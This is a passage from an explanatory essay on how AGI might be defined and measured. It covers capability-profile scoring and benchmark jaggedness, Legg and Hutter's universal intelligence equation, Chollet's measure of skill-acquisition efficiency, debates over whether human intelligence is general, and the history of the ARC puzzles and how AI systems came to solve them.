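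The framework was mostly a plan when DeepMind published it. Burnell and Kelly named the five faculties with the greatest shortage of tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They offered $200,000 in prizes to people who designed tests for them.

### Easy questions asked more than once

*A Definition of AGI* explains the unevenness, or jaggedness, of current systems fairly simply. Models do well where training text is plentiful, as in knowledge and mathematics, and badly at basic functions that this text doesn't provide, such as storing new memories. Commentators describe the same unevenness in practical use. Todd noted in early 2026 that models could answer difficult scientific questions but were worse than almost anyone at running a vending machine while a customer tried to scam them. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets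 Dumb* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured jaggedness on easy questions. Its benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team gave the questions to 18 models and checked whether each model succeeded every time.

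An ordinary benchmark score, pass@1, is the share of questions that a model gets right in a single attempt. The generous measure, pass@4, counts a question as correct if at least one of four attempts is right, and the strict measure, pass^4, only if all four are. The family versions extend these measures to the related questions. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on the generous family measure. On the strict family measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the two family measures ran from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

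Part of that gap arises because errors compound across questions. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, would get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. People also miscount mugs occasionally, so the fair comparison is with how often a person gets every question in a family right on repeated attempts, which would also be below 100%.

The team kept an opening question for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. Because the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks, the scores cannot show how often a model fails at everyday questions in general. They do show that known weak spots persisted in newer models, though Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the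 previous six months.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which suggests that it often misreads the picture before it starts reasoning. GPT-5 had the same weakness in 2025, when it earned none of the 2 points for visual reasoning. Performance on the exam was also jagged within a single ability. A profile that gives vision one score can show that a system is better at mathematics than at vision, but not that it counts the same mugs correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

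### Whether human categories suit machines

The main argument for starting from human abilities is that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues add that in broad tasks a system can use a strong ability to make up for a missing one, whereas narrow tests expose the gap. Knowing that a model has no long-term memory is more useful to a developer than knowing that it failed a quarter of its office assignments.

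CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree produces no differences in test scores, so the statistics cannot detect it. Nobody needed an intelligence test to check whether a person who can do calculus can also count mugs. Testers do need to check such basic abilities in machines, but a list drawn from human differences may leave them out. DeepMind's framework partly avoids this problem by also drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science.

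Human tests also assume that certain skills occur together, and Mitchell questioned whether this holds for machines that take the bar exam. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological literature on testing it. Studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that many capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training, which is some evidence of a common factor in machines. But this may only mean that larger models received more of every kind of training, and it does not guarantee that a model that passes one vision test will pass the next.

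The human categories are hardest to apply to memory. A developer can give a model a very long context window, so that it takes in more text at once, or let it search its old notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become inefficient and break down when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead judges only what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. This approach seems more consistent, since people keep diaries and nobody doubts that they have memories. If the workarounds do fail on long tasks, a test that lasts several weeks should reveal it without any rule about mechanisms.

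Speed is an even weaker category, because the same model would score higher on faster chips without being more capable. GPT-5 lost 7 of the 10 points for speed, mainly because it handled images and sound slowly.

### Equal weights and a full score

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among many, chosen to favour breadth. Different weights would change the total considerably. GPT-5 averaged 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven abilities. If the first three counted for half of the total, its score would be 68% instead of 57%, and if they counted for a tenth, it would be 46%. The weights within abilities are harder to defend. For example, drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth 1 point, the same as all of planning.

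No weighting would have given GPT-5 a full score, so the choice of weights matters much less for a claim that AGI has arrived than for claims about progress. A headline saying that AI is "57% of the way to AGI" depends almost entirely on the weights, and the remaining points may not be as easy to gain as the earlier ones.

General intelligence may not require a full score. A person blind from birth would lose most of the points for vision and several of those for working memory, but nobody would call that person's intelligence narrow. The paper describes 100% as the score of a highly proficient individual who has mastered every area, a standard well above a college degree.

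A score of 100% may also be too low a bar for AGI. Todd suspects that a system with that score would still lack abilities that are hard to benchmark. The paper's sample tasks are in English and mostly short, and its score is not meant to directly predict which jobs a system could take over. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by two of the paper's authors, defends the more modest aim of specifying something precisely enough for forecasters to argue about the same thing. It does not claim that this is exactly what other researchers mean by AGI.

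Chollet's objection to work benchmarks applies here too, because a developer could raise the total by training a model on each ability in turn. Only 11 of the 100 points, 10 for memory storage and one for adaptation, directly test whether a system can learn something new.

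## AGI as learning any task as well as a human does

Definitions of AGI based on learning measure what a system can learn to do, and give little or no weight to what it could already do when the test began. They differ on how to count the knowledge a system starts with and on whether people are the right standard of comparison.

### Reward in every computable environment

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition that would apply equally to people, flies, robots and chess programs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled many informal definitions down to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as an equation:

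Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action |
| μ | an environment, such as a game or a maze, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| K(μ) | the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
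| E | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. The limit on total reward determines how patient an agent should be. One agent might find a way to earn 0.9 per turn immediately, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Because total reward is limited, each environment's later rewards have to be smaller, and how quickly they shrink determines how much speed matters.

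The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

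Deep Blue gets a very low score because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern outside chess. A trivial program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the maximum score. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score. They suspected that human brains might be so specialised for processing human senses that some learning algorithms would compare quite well. The equation therefore ranks agents but does not define a human level, which a definition of AGI needs.

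Nobody can compute the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether each of those would eventually produce the right output or run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are. Legg and Veness acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

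The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another, but for any two machines the difference is at most the fixed length of a program that makes one imitate the other. This difference is negligible relative to the length of a very long program, but it can greatly affect the weights, since ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines the score. The relative weights of these simpler environments are the most sensitive to the choice of machine.

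Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this is not guaranteed if any universal machine is allowed. For example, an agent that presses the same useless button forever can score close to the maximum on a machine constructed to favor it. The machine gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent presses that button, but gives no further reward once it presses another, so pressing the button is close to the best possible strategy. A version of AIXI designed for this machine would press the button too, and would do terribly on an ordinary one. Such machines are contrived, but there is no agreed criterion for a natural one, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is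 "entirely subjective".

### How developers can buy skill

The equation does not penalize an agent for having built-in knowledge. Deep Blue scores badly because it plays only one game, not because engineers supplied its knowledge of chess. A program with ready-made strategies for an enormous number of simple environments would score well. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a definition designed to address the problem that a system's skill can come from something other than its own ability to learn.

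Chollet traces the problem to two old ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, wanted machines to do new tasks that nobody had prepared them for. Chollet argues that the field mostly followed Minsky, and that developers can "buy" success at a known task in two ways.

One way to make a program skilled at a task is to build in knowledge. An engineer can study a question from an IQ test, work out the answer and write the method down as a program. The program then solves such questions, but the intelligence was the engineer's. The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good action, and plays by looking up the one most similar to the current situation. With enough stored situations, it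 can reach any level of skill, and all of its skill comes from data. It still cannot handle a situation unlike those it has stored, and doubling the data for the same game does not change that.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. The system could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

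People have to learn chess with the same mind that learns everything else, so their skill at it is good evidence of general ability. Deep Blue showed that this inference fails for machines. Chollet uses this to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. In his view, people who make that complaint confuse a chess program with the intelligence of the researchers who created it.

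He puts systems on a spectrum according to how different a new situation can be from those they have already met.

| Generalization | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | cases with no uncertainty | a tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game |
| Local | new cases of a known task | a program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | unforeseen situations in a family of related tasks | a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
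| Extreme | entirely new tasks with only an abstract similarity to earlier ones | people |

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the tasks within human experience. In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization.

Chollet wants a test to consist of tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. He calls the ability to handle such tasks developer-aware generalization. Some situations are new only to the system. For example, a particular photograph of a cat may be new to a classifier, but its developer expected it to receive photographs of cats. A benchmark with a wide range of published tasks does not meet Chollet's condition, since a developer can prepare a system for each one.

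### Skill relative to prior knowledge and experience

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

"Value" is a subjective weight for how much skill at the task matters. Priors, experience and generalization difficulty are all proportions of the information in the shortest program that can do the task well enough. Priors are the proportion that the system has before training. Experience is the proportion that it receives during training, counting at each step only information that is both relevant to the task and new to the system. Repetition therefore adds to the experience of a slow learner that still needs it, but not to that of a fast learner.

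Generalization difficulty measures how far the behaviour that does well in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that was perfect in training. It is the proportion of the solution that is still missing given the original system and the shortest program that handles every training case. For example, suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits might be "true if above zero". If the correct label for −0.1 is then "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds.

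This does not contradict Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, because they apply it to explanations of the environment, and Chollet is talking about programs for behaviour. He argues that being ready for something new often requires keeping information that seems useless. For example, he says a child who learned only the behaviour that brought the most sweets before the age of ten would be badly prepared for later life.

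Suppose the shortest program that plays an unfamiliar card game well is 1,000 bits long. Three systems reach the same level of skill, which counts as 1, and the value of the task is also 1.

| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | at most 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 | at most 0.17 |

A and B play equally well, so a definition based on performance cannot distinguish them. Both began with 100 of the 1,000 bits, but A needed 300 bits of relevant information to reach this level and B needed 900. A's score is two and a half times B's because, with priors included, A used 400 bits and B used 1,000.

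C's engineers programmed most of the game into it, so it needed very little practice. A test that counted only practice would rank it first, but Chollet's measure ranks it last because of its priors. They increase the denominator, and they also limit the numerator, because a system that already contains 85% of the solution can be missing at most 15%.

The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time loses credit. The result is useful only for comparisons, so a score of 1.25 does not mean 125% of human intelligence.

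The measure has the same practical weakness as universal intelligence, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly and which vary with the reference machine. Chollet intends it as a guide for researchers, who could work with computable approximations, and does not present it as the one true definition of intelligence.

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same, so anyone measuring intelligence has to choose which problems matter. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, while Chollet favours tasks that matter to people. His choice suits a definition of AGI better, because the term already refers to a machine as general as a human, but it makes the measure depend on a value judgement.

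### The ARC Prize definition

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle benchmarks based on Chollet's paper, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The foundation calls automating most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

ARC Prize's short definition mentions efficiency but not breadth. Chollet's formal definition, which ARC Prize quotes directly afterwards, adds breadth by referring to "a scope of tasks". If that scope is everything people can learn, a machine meets the definition only if it can acquire any skill a human can, from about as much experience as a human needs.

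A system could meet the requirement of breadth without learning efficiently. For example, it might be able to master any human skill but need a million times as many examples as a person. It could take over every job for which someone can supply the examples, but it would be useless in the first months of a job that nobody had done before. Chollet cited work in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive from labelled examples, whereas most people learn in well under a hundred hours.

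A system could also be efficient without being broad. Suppose a program can learn any new board game from the rule book and five practice games, but cannot learn to drive or write a letter. It matches human learning efficiency on every task it can learn, but it is clearly narrow AI. The short definition would count it as AGI unless the reader remembers the intended scope, so the wording should include breadth.

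Chollet's formula does not solve this problem by itself, because it averages only over tasks in the chosen scope, and his definition of a system's own scope leaves out whatever the system cannot learn. He deals with breadth before applying the formula, by saying that a comparison with human intelligence makes sense only if the system can learn the same range of tasks as a typical person. The systems being compared must then reach the same level of skill, and he suggests using the level of a human expert. If their priors are similar, the system that needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent.

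In this definition, efficiency concerns information, not money or electricity, so a system that needs only five examples counts as an efficient learner even if it uses the output of a power station. Chollet says the definition could also include computation, time, energy and risk, and ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC benchmark, counts actions. Legg and Hutter object to including computing resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They do value efficient use of data, and their equation measures it indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards and scores lower.

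### Fixed weights and continual learning

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still pick up the rules of a new game from a description and a few examples in its context window. It loses those rules when the conversation ends unless the software around it saves them. If AGI is defined by learning, it matters a great deal whether such a model learns at all or only uses abilities it acquired in training.

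A model with fixed weights can still qualify as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence. They describe an agent as a rule that takes the whole history of its interactions and chooses the next action. The agent can learn without the rule changing, because the history keeps growing. AIXI, their perfect learner, is a fixed rule of this kind. A language model that takes its whole history as input has the same form, although its context window limits the length of that history and AIXI has no such limit.

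Chollet draws a stricter distinction between an intelligent system and the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of what the system can do at one task. In one of his examples, the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, a released language model would be a product of intelligence, not an intelligent system. But in his other example, the intelligent system is a program that takes a few ARC puzzle grids and writes a program that solves the puzzle. A language model can do this with fixed weights. If one treats the model and its context as one system, that system is a learner by the same standard, so the framework does not settle the dispute.

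The formula doesn't require lasting memory either. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system starts each new task with only what its makers built in. A system that learned every task as fast as a person but then forgot it could therefore still get an excellent score. He notes that one could extend the framework to lifelong learning, which would bring it closer to how people and animals learn, across many overlapping tasks with no clear boundaries.

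The case for requiring continual learning, the ability to keep learning new things while retaining the old, is that what is learned on one task often helps with later ones. An accountant who discovers in March that a client always files invoices under the wrong month will check for it in April. After a year, hundreds of such discoveries make the accountant far more useful than an equally clever newcomer. A model that starts afresh every morning can't improve in this way. This weakness was one reason Legg thought current systems would fail his test of minimal AGI.

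Notes saved by a harness can preserve the fact about the invoices, but it is harder to write down a sense of which irregularities are worth a phone call. Changing the weights removes the need to write it down, but can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new tasks ruins its performance on old ones.

The argument against treating continual learning as the missing ingredient of AGI is that it is a separate ability from efficient learning and generalization. A system could update its weights every night for years and still need a thousand examples to learn each new thing. It could also retain everything it learned and still be unable to deal with anything unlike its examples. Continual learning would not supply training data where none exists, either. A system with these limits would be no closer to AGI in the respect that the ARC Prize definition emphasises.

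Both arguments seem right, because they concern different requirements. A definition based on human learning should require retention as well as efficiency, since people keep a skill after the conversation in which they learned it. As with tests of memory, it should not matter whether the system stores what it has learned in its weights or in a file.

### Whether human intelligence is general

All this takes people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots.

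Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He has adapted to chess as well as any human has, yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. They say that Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people, but that humans in general are bad at it.

Chollet had already collected similar evidence. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, probably because it resembles ordinary navigation. They are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but not in four. He compares general intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb mountains and do many things that evolution did not prepare the human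 body for, but could not survive on Venus.

He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. Demis Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and that their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny part of all possible problems.

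The reply counts against the claim that humans can learn anything, but it is a much weaker objection to a definition of AGI that asks for a machine as general as a human. "General" is a relative term here, like "tall", and a person can be tall without being taller than a tree. If human generality is narrower than people imagine, AGI in this sense is a more modest target. Goldfeder and colleagues expect critics to call the dispute semantic, and answer that the wording of a field's goal affects what researchers try to build. This is a fair point, since a machine that could reason easily in four dimensions would be valuable, and a test restricted to human tasks would not measure that ability.

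Goldfeder and colleagues also object that universal intelligence is not a feasible goal, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter's equation gives every agent a score without setting a passing score, and it puts most of the weight on simple environments. The lack of a practical test, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a much more serious problem.

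Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They recommend specialised systems, with different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

SAI is narrower than universal intelligence, because outside the human range it includes only useful tasks. Although Goldfeder and colleagues object to generality, SAI covers at least as wide a range of tasks as the human-centred definitions it would replace, since it includes everything that humans can do, and it sets a higher standard of skill. Unlike those definitions, it requires the ability to become a specialist instead of mastery of everything at once. This makes it close to Chollet's position, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge.

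Speed alone is also a weaker measure than the one Chollet proposed. System C in the card game example would look like the fastest learner because it started with most of the answer, and any system would look faster on better chips. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so testers would still have to choose them.

### Whether the route to a result matters

A more basic objection to learning definitions is that only results matter. Legg and Hutter do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments. Philosophers have imagined an unintelligent machine that passes every test by looking up answers in a table, but such a table would be too large to build.

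Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when one only wants the specified task done. A company that needs a chess machine has no reason to care how much data went into it. The disagreement concerns tasks that nobody specified in advance. For those tasks, how a system acquired its skill is evidence of how well it will do. Legg and Hutter themselves remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The two players' results under the original rules would not have shown this difference.

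Luck can also make results misleading. In another example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one by one and hands over each note if the player says "yes". After twelve rounds, any sensible player would say "yes" again. Unknown to the player, saying "yes" in the thirteenth round gets them shot, and a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed, so they average performance over many environments.

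Much of the dispute disappears if the test includes enough unforeseen tasks, because a system that merely stored answers would fail. Disagreement remains over a system that learned from an immense amount of data and can now handle whatever comes up as well as a person. Chollet's equation would lower this system's score substantially for the data it used, while Legg and Hutter's would not lower it at all. A scientist who wants to know how well the system learns has to make that deduction, but anyone concerned only with economic effects can ignore it.

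### Counting what the learner already knew

A tester making that deduction for a language model would have to know how much of the solution to each task the model had acquired from its training text. Chollet's measure counts only relevant knowledge, so having read about French history would lead to almost no deduction on a grid puzzle. The training text contains thousands of sonnets and instructions for writing them, so a model's success at writing one is little evidence of learning. Most tasks lie somewhere in between. Even someone with the complete training text could not calculate how much of a solution came from it, because the proportion depends on the shortest program that solves the task.

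People also start with priors. Chollet relies on the theory of core knowledge, which holds that humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. He argues that these innate priors cannot be very large, because evolution transfers information into genes slowly and can record only features of the world that stay the same for a long time, and because people share much of their core knowledge with other primates.

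Chollet treats inborn ways of learning, such as the expectation that events have causes, as part of the intelligence that a test should measure, not as prior knowledge. The same ought to apply to machines. Training on the internet gives a model many facts, but it may also teach the model a way of learning, such as how to pick up a pattern from a few examples. If all of its training counts as prior knowledge, the model looks like a poor learner that started out knowing a great deal, but it looks far better if the training counts as its equivalent of evolution. Chollet accepts that the boundary between prior knowledge and ways of learning is fluid even in people, and says that the ability to navigate in two dimensions could belong on either side.

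Calculating priors in full is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. A test should list the priors it assumes and use tasks that require nothing else, so that neither language nor schooling helps. He adds that testers should not use the test on AI systems with more extensive priors. Taken literally, this would exclude every large language model from a comparison with people.

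ARC Prize tests language models on puzzles that need only core knowledge, so anything else a model has read should help it little. The comparison with humans is fair only if the model's training data did not include the puzzles themselves or close imitations of them.

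## How the ARC puzzles test abstract reasoning and how models came to solve them

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a first attempt at a test that fits his definition of intelligence. It consists of grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles are easy for people but stayed very hard for AI systems for five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, the best models were solving almost all of ARC-AGI-1 and over 90% of ARC-AGI-2.

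### A puzzle step by step

A puzzle begins with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair has an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's hidden rule produces from it. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns of cells in at most ten colours. The solver then receives a new input grid and must construct the output grid. People see the colours on a screen, while a language model usually receives the grids as lists of numbers, with one digit for each colour.

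In this invented example, every grid has a single row, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Pair 2 | 0 0 2 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Pair 3 | 1 0 0 2 0 | 1 2 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 1 0 0 0 0 2 | ? |

The red cell moves three places to the right in the first pair but only one in the second, so the rule cannot be to move a fixed distance. "Move right until you touch blue" fits both pairs but fails on the third, where red moves left. "Move towards blue until you touch it" fits all three and gives 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 for the test.

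Another rule fits all three pairs: put red in the second cell from the end where blue is. In the test, that would put red on top of blue. A rule can therefore reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong, so the solver has to judge which of the fitting rules the puzzle's author intended.

The solver decides the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Some puzzles have two or more test grids, and the solver must get all of them right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, but ARC Prize allows two, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

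To solve the example, one has to treat the red cell as the same object before and after it moves, notice that it stops on contact, and see its movement as directed at something. These are among the core knowledge priors that ARC's designers assume every solver has. The others are counting, adding and comparing quantities up to about ten, and simple geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) write in *ARC Prize 2024* that children typically acquire these notions before the age of four. ARC Prize explains that the puzzles contain no words because a test in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems without extensive training on text.

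People wrote the puzzles by hand. Chollet avoided generating them with a program because a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve every puzzle it made.

### Public and hidden puzzles

A developer can train a model on any puzzle that is available online, so the official scores come from hidden ones.

| Set | Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
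| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and possibly companies whose models it tests |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize only |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their developers' computers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send it the puzzles over the internet, and some puzzles may leak. Contest entries run on a machine without internet access, so ARC Prize can safely test them on the private set. A contest score and a commercial model's score therefore usually come from different puzzles. This matters little for ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize made the three evaluation sets equally hard for people, with average human accuracy matched to within one percentage point. It did not do this for ARC-AGI-1, whose public evaluation puzzles seem to be easier than the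 private ones.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 is also less certain. Two people tried the private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. Researchers at New York University later tested online crowd-workers on the public puzzles. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* reports that the 1,729 workers averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the evaluation set. Ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. A system that scored 80% on the evaluation set would be well above the average worker but well below the two original testers.

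### Program search

The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted 913 teams, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force program search.

This method starts from a library of simple operations that a programmer has written, such as mirroring a grid, recolouring an object or moving it until it touches something. The computer tries combinations of these operations one by one, discards any that fails to turn every demonstration input into the correct output, and applies a surviving combination to the test grid. On the example above, it would discard "mirror the grid" at the first pair and "move red right until contact" at the third.

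The drawback is the number of combinations. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two but 100 million of four. A search can also return the rule that puts red in the second cell, because the demonstrations don't exclude it. Better libraries eventually raised the best score from this method alone to 40%.

Neural networks did far worse at first. None of those in the 2020 contest scored above 1%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, solved no puzzles. By early 2024, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best ARC score from any method was about 34%. Later that year, GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% when testers simply asked for the answer. According to Chollet and colleagues, such models score poorly because they relate a new situation to ones in their training data, and their weights do not adapt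 when a puzzle requires a new combination of what they have learned.

A language model can still be a good source of candidate programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them all on the demonstration pairs and asked the model to repair the most promising programs that failed. This system scored 43% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% for the same model answering directly. Chollet and colleagues estimate that generating about 100 million programs per puzzle would raise the score to 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They therefore argue that a score reflects both the method and its computing budget.

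### Test-time training in ARC Prize 2024

The ARC Prize 2024 contest offered $600,000 to the first team that solved 85% of the private puzzles and published its code. Each entry could run for up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, about $10 worth of computing, without internet access. Nobody claimed the grand prize. A team called the ARChitects won the contest with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible because it kept its code secret.

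Both teams relied on test-time training, which MindsAI had pioneered for ARC the year before. This method briefly trains a language model on each puzzle's demonstration pairs before the model answers, adjusting weights that are normally fixed.

Three pairs are very little to learn from, so the system makes altered copies. In the example, replacing red with green and blue with yellow creates a new pair with the same rule. Mirroring a pair turns movement to the right into movement to the left, which helps the model learn that the direction depends on where blue is. The adapted model then predicts the output grid without writing down a rule. The ARChitects also checked whether an answer stayed the same when they altered the puzzle in these ways, and preferred answers that did.

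In 2024 no system that predicted grids directly scored above 11% without updating its weights. Program search and direct prediction solved noticeably different puzzles. The best systems that used only one of these methods scored around 40%, and the leading entries combined the two.

Teams also trained their models beforehand on large numbers of imitation puzzles. One collection contained 400,000, and a program could produce unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for in this way.

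ARC Prize kept a separate leaderboard for systems that used commercial models. These could use up to $10,000 in model fees, roughly 1,000 times the contest budget. The best one in 2024, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, almost the same as the contest winner's score on the private set, so the method evidently mattered more than the budget at that stage.

### o3 and long chains of reasoning

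That changed in December 2024, within weeks of the end of the contest, when ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. On the example, it could propose that red moves three places, check this against the second pair, reject it and try another rule. A model that answers at once has to start filling in the output grid before it has tested any rule.

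ARC Prize ran o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles with two budgets (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Responses generated per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | about 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | about 57 million | $4,560 |

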